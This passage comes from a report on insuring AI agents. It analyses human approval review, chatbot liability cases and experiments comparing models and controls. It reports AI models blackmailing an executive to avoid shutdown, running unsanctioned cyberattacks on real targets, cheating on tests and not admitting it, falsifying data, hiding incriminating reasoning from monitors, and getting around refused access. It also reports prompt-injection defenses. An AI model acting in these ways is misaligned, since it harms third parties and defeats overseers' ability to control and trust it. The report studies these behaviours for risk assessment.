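Other results are less favorable to automated review. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In Yan's study, people approving each action blocked about 6 percentage points more overreach than the automated reviewer did. Yan used everyday tasks and a different automated reviewer, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but an insurer shouldn't assume the 89 percent figure applies to a refund agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes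 changes to live systems.

When a model replaces the human reviewer, an underwriter again has to consider a model's disposition, because an inspector can confirm that the check is on but not how it will judge a particular action. A blind spot in a check that thousands of customers share also adds to the insurer's accumulation risk, since it could affect many of them at once, whereas a tired human reviewer affects only one company.

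### Testing the reviewer

An insurer can start with the approval records. A reviewer who answers 200 prompts in ten minutes spends an average of three seconds on each, far below the 16-second median for even the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. That is good evidence that the reviewer is clicking without reading. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have stepped away, and people in the study took longer with the full log than with the summary without catching more problems.

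Refusal rates are useful for comparing reviewers within a company. If one reviewer refuses 4 percent of payment requests and a colleague with the same queue refuses none, the insurer should ask why. But the insurer shouldn't set a minimum refusal rate, because reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless requests.

Planted test cases directly measure how often reviewers catch problems. An inspector can copy Anthropic's method and change only the text on the reviewer's screen, so approving a test has no effect. Tests should appear both early and late in the working day, and staff shouldn't know which prompts are tests. A precise estimate requires more than a handful of tests. Catching 15 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 53 to 89 percent, while catching 75 of 100 narrows the range to about 66 to 82 percent. A company with several reviewers can reach 100 tests in a few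 weeks by giving each reviewer one or two a day.

The insurer should also check whether the reviewer has the authority to stop the agent, not just to reject one request, because an agent may try another route to the same result after a refusal. An inspector can test this with a drill to see whether the reviewer can stop the system without calling a manager. The insurer should also ask whether the company judges reviewers by how many requests they clear, which would count careful refusals against them.

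### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

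An inspector could check the Article 14 duties largely by trying the controls, but would have to look at staffing and training for Article 26. Neither article sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch or requires testing them with planted errors, so a company could have a trained reviewer and a working stop button and still miss most harmful requests. The Act also doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Act's strictest rule on human review covers remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 45 percent of errors, together they would catch about 70 percent, but they would probably catch fewer if both were looking at the same misleading screen.

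These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most coding and refund agents fall outside the high-risk category. An insurer that wants competent reviewers with the power to stop an agent will have to require them in its own policy. The same is true under AIUC-1, where human approval is optional.

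### The case for weak review

Even a reviewer who catches very little can be worth keeping for the worst actions. In the example above, irreversible harm costs the company an average of $8,000 a day if nobody reviews anything. Catching 5 percent of it saves $400 a day, and reading the ten relevant prompts takes three to six minutes. Reading the other 190 would save only another $6 a day.

Review also slows the agent down. At 16 seconds per decision, one person can approve at most 225 actions an hour, so the prompt acts as a crude rate limit even if that person approves everything. The limit would matter for an agent that issues thousands of small refunds, because somebody else might notice the pattern before the losses grew.

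The other argument for human review is that it establishes who is responsible. A record that a named employee approved a payment helps an insurer determine whether the agent acted without required approval, which is one of the events that Cowbell's policy covers. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know their name will be on the record. But it is fair to hold reviewers responsible only if they had a realistic chance of spotting the problem. A clerk who gets 200 uninformative prompts a day has little chance of doing so. The clerk's approvals mostly give the company someone to blame, and they are weak grounds for an insurer to offer a discount for human oversight.

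## Chatbots that caused harm within their permissions

Approval prompts and permissions govern what an AI system does, but a customer-service chatbot that only answers questions can still cause a loss when people believe its answers. CyberCube, a company that models risks for insurers, points out that AI can do harm through a flawed answer while working as designed, with no attacker involved. Narrow permissions limit the harm from wrong actions much more than the harm from wrong answers, because the harm from an answer depends on who reads it and what they do next.

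### Air Canada's refund rule

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought one at full price, travelled and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after the trip. In February 2024, in Moffatt v. Air Canada, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements.

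PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company "owns what its model said". One small-claims decision can't establish such broad agreement, since other courts don't have to follow it, but a deployer would be unwise to count on a different result.

Moffatt relied on what Air Canada's chatbot told him, and the tribunal made the airline pay. Forbidding the chatbot to issue refunds would not have protected Air Canada, because the chatbot didn't issue one.

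A more promising control is a set of approved source texts. The software finds the relevant passage, and the model answers from it instead of from memory. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that this reduces invented answers, but that the benefit depends heavily on whether the texts are accurate, complete and up to date. An inspector can check those things by reading the list of texts and comparing the bereavement policy on it with the airline's current rules. Finding out how often the model still misstates the policy requires testing. An airline could avoid most of that uncertainty by having the software display the policy word for word, which would prevent the model from inventing a deadline, though it might still choose the wrong policy.

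The chatbot's reply to Moffatt included a link to the right page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have trusted one part of the website over another.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is also unclear what went wrong inside it. *The coverage gap*, an article on how insurers are responding to AI, says the chatbot invented the discount, but an employee may instead have written a mistaken scripted answer. In that case, someone would have had to check the approved text against the policy to find the mistake.

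Air Canada could also have sent every refund question to staff. An inspector can easily verify that rule if customers choose "refunds" from a menu. If customers type freely, a model has to classify a question about a grandmother's funeral as a refund question, and it will sometimes fail.

### Wolf River Electric's claim against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. According to *The coverage gap*, Wolf River alleges that an Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, which cost it $25 million in sales during 2024, and it is seeking more than $110 million. PYMNTS described the suit as still under way on 14 July 2026.

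Wolf River did not choose or configure the AI it blames. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats a platform as the deployer when its own AI answers the public. By that rule, Google is both the developer and the deployer here, and any useful control was Google's. Google may also have less legal protection than it has for ordinary search results. According to a Moody's Analytics report cited by Hindustan Times, the American law that shields websites from liability for other people's content may protect AI companies less, because they contribute materially to what their systems write.

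A company can't limit its search engine to a short list of approved texts, but it can require that a source support any accusation the search engine displays. Suppose a news article reports that the attorney general has sued another solar company, and the model writes that the lawsuit is against Wolf River Electric. Ordinary software can check whether the article contains the name "Wolf River Electric" and withhold the summary if it doesn't. If the article mentions both companies, a second model has to determine which one the attorney general sued, and it may make the same mistake as the first.

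A topic limit has a similar weakness. Google could turn off summaries for any search that combines a company's name with words such as "lawsuit" or "fraud", and an inspector could read the word list and test it. But a false accusation could still appear when someone searches for the company's reviews.

Google could block AI summaries for searches containing one company's name. This control works only after the first complaint, but it is the easiest one to check in this case, because an inspector could measure the time from complaint to block. If Wolf River's figure is right and the losses were spread evenly over 2024, each day of delay cost about $68,000. A fast correction procedure is therefore a fallback for false statements, although it can't bring back customers who have already cancelled.

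### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed a wrongful-death suit in a Florida federal court against Google and Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. She alleged that the chatbots were responsible for the death of her 14-year-old son. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes his relationship with one of these characters, which lasted several months before he died by suicide.

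Loughran and Jones's *Artificial intelligence on trial* describes Garcia's suit as the first to allege bodily injury from interaction with an AI chatbot. The defendants argued that a chatbot is a service, so the law on defective products should not apply. The court disagreed and refused to dismiss the case, because Garcia's claims concerned alleged design defects, such as the lack of age verification. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. In January 2026 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no trial established what caused the death.

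An output filter, which checks each message before the user sees it, is poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm. Jiao and colleagues note that months of conversation can harm a user even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. They recommend evaluating whole sessions, letting guardians see how a child uses the service, and requiring escalation when a user shows signs of self-harm.

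A limit on session length is much easier to inspect than any of these. An inspector can talk to the chatbot until the time runs out, then try to start again to see whether the limit applies to the account or only to one conversation. But a working limit may do little good. Nobody has shown how the danger varies with time spent, and cutting off a distressed user without offering other help could make matters worse.

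The company could also route such users to a crisis service. An inspector can confirm that an alert reaches a trained person and measure how long that takes, but a model usually has to decide when to send it. Similarly, anyone can see whether a new account has to pass an age check, but finding out how many children get through requires testing.

### Filters with error rates

The controls in these cases nearly all have a part that an inspector can verify and a part that depends on a model's judgement.

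| Control | What an inspector can verify | What needs measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Approved source texts | Which texts the system uses and whether they are current | How often answers depart from them |
| Topic limit | The word list or menu that blocks a topic | How often a model misses the topic in other words |
| Output filter | Whether it is on and its blocks hold | Harmful answers missed and harmless ones stopped |
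| Handover to staff | Whether a person responds, and how fast | How often a model notices the need |
| Session limit | The timer and whether a user can restart | Whether shorter sessions reduce harm |
| Age check | Whether every account must pass it | How many children it admits |

A filter can be simple software, such as a rule that blocks any answer containing a bank account number. But a filter that catches false refund policies has to compare the answer's meaning with the real policy, so it will usually be another model. The underwriter then needs error rates for both the chatbot and the filter.

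Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, 100 of them wrong, and each wrong answer costs an average of $800, for a yearly loss of $80,000. A filter that catches 80 of the wrong answers saves $64,000. If the filter also stops 2 percent of the correct answers, and staff handle everything it stops at $6 each, the 2,078 extra enquiries cost about $12,500, and the company still saves about $51,500. If the filter stops 15 percent of the correct answers, the enquiries cost about $90,400, which is more than the filter saves. The company would then probably loosen the filter or switch it off, so a high catch rate during an inspection doesn't guarantee much about the rest of the year.

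A tester can plant false answers to estimate what share gets caught, but the estimate holds only for falsehoods like the planted ones.

### Kenneally's count of 357 incidents

In *Artificial Insurance*, Erin Kenneally (2025), who researches AI insurance, examined how often ordinary cybersecurity would prevent such losses. She judged how well each of 11 controls that cyber insurers commonly require addressed each of 15 kinds of AI risk, and found an average gap of about 78 percent. The figure comes from her expert judgement, not claims data, and she presents it as groundwork for later measurement.

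In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) coded 357 public incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, taken from sources such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. For each one, she recorded the type of risk and the severity, and assessed whether a standard cyber control, if already in place, could plausibly have interrupted the harm or materially reduced it.

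| Effect of standard cyber controls | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No applicable control | 329 | 92% |
| Partial help | 28 | 8% |
| Full prevention | 0 | 0% |

The result makes sense for disputes like the three above, none of which began with an intruder. MFA and software updates help keep intruders out, but, as Kenneally told Hinton, such measures can't establish that an authorised AI decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority".

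But the 92 percent is not an estimate for a typical insured deployer. Newspapers and databases record incidents that attract attention, and a chatbot's wrong answer about a delivery date rarely does. Deepfakes (fake voices, videos or images that imitate a real person) may also make up much of Kenneally's sample. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reports that 179 of the AI Incident Database's 346 cases for 2025 involved deepfakes. If Kenneally's sample had the same share, about 185 of her cases would involve them, and many of those would be scams in which no legitimate business had deployed the AI. Even if cyber controls would not have helped in any of the 185, they would also not have helped in 144 of the other 172, or 84 percent. Her main finding would still hold, but it would rest on fewer relevant cases.

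Kenneally coded the incidents herself, and judging what would have prevented an accident is hard to do consistently. She also has a commercial interest in the finding that existing controls miss most incidents, because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk.

Most importantly, she tested ordinary cyber controls, so her result doesn't show that approved source texts, topic limits or transaction caps would fail, and she doesn't believe they are pointless. In her 2025 paper, she recommends that insurers require companies to validate AI outputs before using them in critical decisions, and to have people oversee those decisions. She also recommends adapting two familiar cyber controls, log monitoring and restrictions on powerful accounts, to AI systems. Her June 2026 paper, *Governance Controls Beget Coverage*, sets out the controls that underwriters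 should look for, according to Hinton. An insurer can't learn from a list of recommendations how many of the 357 incidents those controls would have stopped. Someone could find out by recoding the same cases against the new list, ideally with two coders who have no stake in the answer.

Insurers' records can't yet replace public incidents as evidence. Resilience (2026), a cyber insurer, recorded no losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026, but that figure would leave out a chatbot that misstates a refund policy without being attacked. In a report described in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial warns that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify, and that insurers may file the claim under an older heading such as cyber or product liability. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's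 first loss history* that deployers "barely register" in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits.

### Whether the deployment or the model was at fault

A few incident studies try to separate faults in the deployment from faults in the model, and their results depend heavily on how they define a cause. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Harm appeared most often alongside misuse, weak governance and organisations' failures in deploying the system, and less often alongside model defects. They call the findings provisional because two coders working separately reached only moderate agreement on the type of failure.

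One of their cases shows why it is difficult to agree on an incident's main cause. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers gave each incident one main cause and classed this one as a reliability failure. But they also say that the model's error was ordinary and became serious because the procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before police responded. An insurer could reasonably class it as a missing human review point.

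*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) puts more of the blame on the AI. It attributes most workplace incidents to "misaligned" systems, meaning systems whose traits differ from those workers would have preferred, such as an imaginative assistant where the job needed a practical one. It holds developers responsible when they deliberately designed the unwanted trait. This definition doesn't match an underwriter's division between model and configuration, because an unwanted trait can come from training or from a deployer's instructions.

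In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline. They ran AI agents in each reconstruction and in a matching version without the hazard that the original report blamed. For the Replit deletion, the hazard was a live database that the agent's tests shared. Across five current models, agents made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. Switching from the worst model to the best would therefore have cut these mistakes by a little under half, whereas removing the hazard nearly eliminated them.

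That is strong evidence that deployment matters, but the design favours the result. The researchers accepted a matching version without the hazard only if even a model told to act recklessly caused no harm there, so the rate of harm in those versions was bound to be close to zero. They also studied agents that act through tools. A company can't remove a chatbot's hazard the way it can remove a shared database, because a model that writes answers may always write a false one. A similar experiment could still ask several models Moffatt's question, with and without the current policy among their source texts, and count the wrong answers.

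### What permissions cannot limit

A permission scope does not prevent harm caused by the content of an answer that the system was supposed to give. Such harms include false promises to customers, false accusations against outsiders, conversations that damage the user, invented legal citations, bad professional advice, and text or images that copy protected work. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates reported AI incidents and that lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. Much of the public record therefore involves harms of this kind.

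A system can also discriminate within its permissions, though its output may be a score rather than a sentence. A hiring system needs permission to read applications and rank them. It can use that permission as its deployer intended and still rank women below equally qualified men. An insurer would have to compare the system's decisions across groups to detect this.

Permissions still keep private records out of a chatbot's answers and prevent a false answer from directly causing a payment or a deletion. A company that lets its chatbot both explain the refund policy and issue refunds faces losses from wrong explanations and from wrong refunds, and the payment system can limit only the losses from refunds.

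Some of these losses are larger than Moffatt's. Kenneally found that harmful outputs made up a small share of the incidents she studied but a disproportionately large share of the most severe confirmed ones. Some insurers respond by excluding AI claims altogether. Those that cover them can cap what they pay, which leaves the deployer with the rest of the loss. The largest specialist AI policies cover up to $50 million, and Wolf River is seeking more than twice that.

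## Experiments that change the model or the controls

An experimenter can repeat the same task many times, changing only the model or only the settings. An accident happens once, with one model and one set of permissions, so its record can't show what another model would have done. Swapping the model shows how much disposition matters. In the loss formula, this mainly measures *a*, the rate of harmful attempts. Changing the settings shows how much the controls matter, and testing enforced limits mainly measures *f*, the share of attempts that the controls miss.

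### Different models with the same permissions

Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. It gave 16 models from several developers the same simulated job, reading a company's email, and the same permission to send messages, so differences in behavior came from the models. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rarely did.

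The set-up was highly artificial, because Anthropic wrote the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test. The experiment is good evidence that behaviour can vary widely under the same permissions, but insurers can't use the rates it measured, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

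In a more recent comparison, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be open by accident. AISI was testing whether the agent would stay inside the exercise or attack outsiders. Other AI models simulated every response, so nothing real was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2 percent of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

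Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's. If that ratio carried over to the invented company from the start of this report, replacing Sol with Astra would raise the company's expected yearly loss from $100,000 to about $463,000 without changing its settings. With the narrower permissions, the same replacement would raise it from $10,000 to about $46,000.

The ratio is less precise than it looks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes five runs of each scenario, with up to 200 turns per run. A scenario that provokes an attack once will probably do so again, so a tester learns less from five runs of one scenario than from one run each of five scenarios. AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this activity. The 29.2 percent figure therefore applies to the model without those filters, rather than to the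 product businesses rent, which runs with OpenAI's safeguards on.

### The live-internet runs of July

AISI also accidentally obtained results from agents with real internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had again disabled the classifiers. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Most of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only approved organisations can use.

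| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The raw counts, 17 actions against 2, slightly exaggerate the difference because Mythos 5 had more runs. As a share of runs, its rate was about seven times Sol's. But Sol had only one bad run, so the 95 percent interval for that ratio is about 1 to 55, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a very large one.

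Even that interval is valid only if the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. If one model received more of these prompts than another, the comparison is unfair.

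The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still get through nine runs without incident about 12 percent of the time.

Anthropic later made a better-controlled comparison by restarting the task from one point in the Mythos 5 transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of these replays, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Each model inherited the same history, so differences in earlier choices could not explain the gap. However, the 83 percent applies only to runs that reach that point. If one run in 100 did, Mythos 5 would begin fewer than one such attack per 100 runs.

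Models differ much less on some other kinds of misconduct. AISI tested whether five models would cheat in hacking exercises by using forbidden shortcuts to find a hidden string of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI also reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so an insurer can't rely on an agent's own account of its work instead of running this kind of test.

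### Astra and Sol on other tests

OpenAI's own tests mostly suggest that Astra is a less risky model than Sol, although the supply-chain result might suggest the opposite. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a decoy, a vulnerable server outside the assigned target that also held the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

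The last column of this table multiplies the invented company's $100,000 loss by the ratio from each test, as if that ratio applied to the company's ordinary work.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Expected yearly loss after replacing Sol with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% | $463,000 |
| Attacks on the decoy server | 55.4% | 0% | $0 |
| Working around a warning or refused access | 64% | 19% | $30,000 |
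| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | $18,000 |
| Severe flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | $47,000 |

An insurer could therefore use published results to justify raising the premium more than fourfold or cutting it by four fifths. The zero in the second row is not a credible forecast, and OpenAI warns that a clean result on this test doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary.

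The replayed coding tasks are the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept the conversation up to the last step, and had each model continue from there. A monitoring model then flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. These counts are large enough to establish that Astra was flagged at a lower rate, somewhere between about 30 and 70 percent of Sol's.

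Harmful actions may not have fallen as much as flags did. The monitor judged the agents by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its new model improves on the old one, although it published several unfavourable results in the same document.

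Astra triggered fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. A search of that kind led to the PocketOS deletion, so a similar customer could become more exposed to that kind of loss by switching to a model with fewer flags overall.

### The same model with different instructions

Some settings change what the model reads, and others change what it can do. AISI tested the first kind on Astra by changing the instructions for the hacking exercise. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) after AISI rewrote them to rule it out more explicitly. This 30-fold reduction is much larger than the difference between Astra and Sol in AISI's comparison.

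An instruction can also have no effect. AISI edited the summary that Mythos 5 received of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked. The two results show why an underwriter shouldn't assume that a sentence that works on one model will work on another. They don't show that Astra follows instructions better than Mythos 5, because the two edits differed in content.

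Instructions also did little to contain the July runs. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. The agents could still reach the rest of the internet because nothing on the network enforced the list. AISI is now building detailed network controls into these tests and concludes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

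### The same model with enforced permissions

Researchers have tested enforced permissions mainly against prompt injection. A common test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The agent must complete the user's request while emails, web pages or files contain planted instructions. Testers count how often the attacker succeeds and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

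Progent, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks every tool call against a written rule before allowing it. A rule might let the agent send money only to accounts the user has named. The check is ordinary software, so a planted instruction can't override it. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from about 41 percent to about 2 percent, with little loss of useful work.

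CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), goes further by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. The software tracks where each fact came from and blocks any attempt to send it somewhere the rules don't allow. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a report to the address in the meeting notes. If a stranger has edited the notes, the software can trace the address to an untrusted source and stop the email. The agent completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under these rules, compared with 84 percent without them.

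If CaMeL lowered the invented company's task completion rate by 7 percentage points, staff would have to finish 7,000 more of its 100,000 annual tasks. At $6 each, this would cost $42,000 a year, so CaMeL would pay for itself only if it prevented at least that much in losses. It also doesn't stop planted text from distorting a summary that the user then believes, and permissions don't stop this in chatbots either.

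Changing the model can also reduce prompt injection. On a set of 1,810 attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, OpenAI reports that attackers who had 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27 percent against Sol. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may explain part of the improvement. The benchmarks also differ too much to show whether permissions reduce risk more than a better model does. Wang and colleagues compared the two more fairly by varying both in the same reconstructed accidents, and found that removing the hazard helped far more than choosing the best model.

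### Why the two effects don't add up to 100 percent

It would be convenient to say that the configuration accounts for, say, 70 percent of AI risk and the model for the other 30. One of OpenAI's experiments shows why no such figure exists. OpenAI tested several models in simulated office software, with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the agent when to stop and ask the user. These are the shares of tasks with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak:

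| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Suppose a company switches from Sol with no policy to Astra with the policy, and its rate falls by 15.8 percentage points. If it adds the policy first, the policy removes 10.8 points and the new model removes 5.0, so the policy seems to account for 68 percent of the drop. If it changes the model first, the model removes 15.4 points and the policy only 0.4, or less than 3 percent. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them assigns the policy 35 percent, but that number wouldn't predict what happens if the company removes the policy.

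Multiplying the effects doesn't work either. The policy cut Sol's rate by 57 percent. The same cut would have lowered Astra's rate to about 1.4 percent, but it fell only to 3.0 percent. Even without the policy, Astra probably already avoided many of the mistakes that the policy prevented in Sol.

Enforced limits are sometimes easier to separate from the model than the confirmation policy, which works through the model's judgement. The $200 cap on refunds is one example. But a more capable model may find a way around a weaker barrier. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with hardened security and no deliberate way in, and told models to take it over. In this test, changing only the model raised *f* from zero to one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Sol never succeeded, whereas GPT-6 Astra succeeded in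 all 11 completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

Zero Energy measured what the models could do when told to attack, not how often they would choose to. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped them. No security staff were watching, one Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team might have stopped them. The result still matters to an underwriter because this year's agent may break out of a network that contained last year's.

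How much a human review point helps can also depend on the model. In AISI's supply-chain tests, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated that as approval. A careful human reviewer might have stopped the attacks Astra asked about, but would have had no chance to stop Sol. A company that relies on its agent to ask first therefore has a stronger control with Astra than with Sol. If the company's software instead holds every outside action for approval, it has a control over both models.

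### From test rates to losses

An insurer that used a test rate directly in the loss formula would get an absurdly high estimate. At 29.2 percent, the invented company's agent would attempt 29,200 attacks in 100,000 tasks. With controls that miss one in five and an average loss of $50,000, the expected yearly loss would be $292 million.

The rate is so high because testers look for situations that provoke bad behaviour, which ordinary customers seldom meet. A more useful way to calculate *a* is to add up the situations:

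a = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

Here q is how often a situation arises per task, and r is how often the model does something harmful in that situation. A test measures r for the situation it recreates. The customer's work and configuration determine q, which the test can't measure.

Two hypothetical customers show how this affects the comparison between Astra and Sol. An ordinary programming team's agents run into a warning or refused access once in 1,000 tasks and a nearly impossible hacking exercise once in 100,000. A security-testing firm's agents run into warnings or refused access at the same rate, but a nearly impossible hacking exercise once in 100 tasks. The values of r come from the first and third rows of the table of tests above.

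| Invented customer | Harmful attempts per 10,000 tasks with Sol | With Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Programming team | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Security-testing firm | 12.7 | 31.1 |

Astra is the safer choice for the programming team and the riskier one for the security firm. The calculation unrealistically treats every attempt as equally serious, since OpenAI describes most of its warning scenarios as low-stakes. An insurer would need a separate *L* for each situation. The insurer could get *q* from the customer's logs, which record how often an agent met a refusal or had no legitimate way to finish.

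Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI worries that the 29.2 percent figure from its supply-chain tests overstates the danger outside simulations, because Astra may attack only when it correctly recognises one. But Mythos 5 attacked real targets in July, and AISI's later work found that it often justified doing so by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated.

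Apollo's result for Astra also depended on running the test many times. With 100 runs, the number it used for Sol, Apollo would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsified data.

### The model as a rating factor

A rating factor is a fact about the customer that an insurer uses to calculate the premium, such as a driver's age or a building's construction. Trout and colleagues recommend using the AI system's specifications, safeguards and performance evaluation scores as rating factors for AI cover. The experiments support including the model's name and version among those specifications. The logs record which model handled each task, so an insurer can check the model as easily as it can check a permission.

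An insurer needs more than the model's name. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy at a median cost of $168 per success, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the cost of an attack can differ between versions with similar names. AISI and OpenAI ran many of their tests at the highest reasoning setting, and a customer may use a lower one. The insurer should also record whether the developer's filters and monitoring are active, because a customer with special access may be allowed to run the model without some of them.

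The discount an insurer gives for a control should also depend on the model. An insurer that gave Sol users a 57 percent discount for the confirmation policy would have some evidence for it. If a customer moved to Astra and kept the discount, the insurer would be rewarding a setting that cut the rate of harmful outcomes by only 12 percent. The insurer needs a table of prices for each combination of model and control, with separate tables for the security firm and the programming team.

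Model updates are the hardest part. If the security firm's expected loss is $100,000 a year with Sol and the firm switches to Astra halfway through the policy, its expected loss for the year rises to about $172,000. The insurer could require notice before the firm changes models and adjust the premium from the date of the change, or it could cover only the model named in the policy. Either approach is easier if the firm stays on a specific version instead of accepting whichever one the developer currently supplies.

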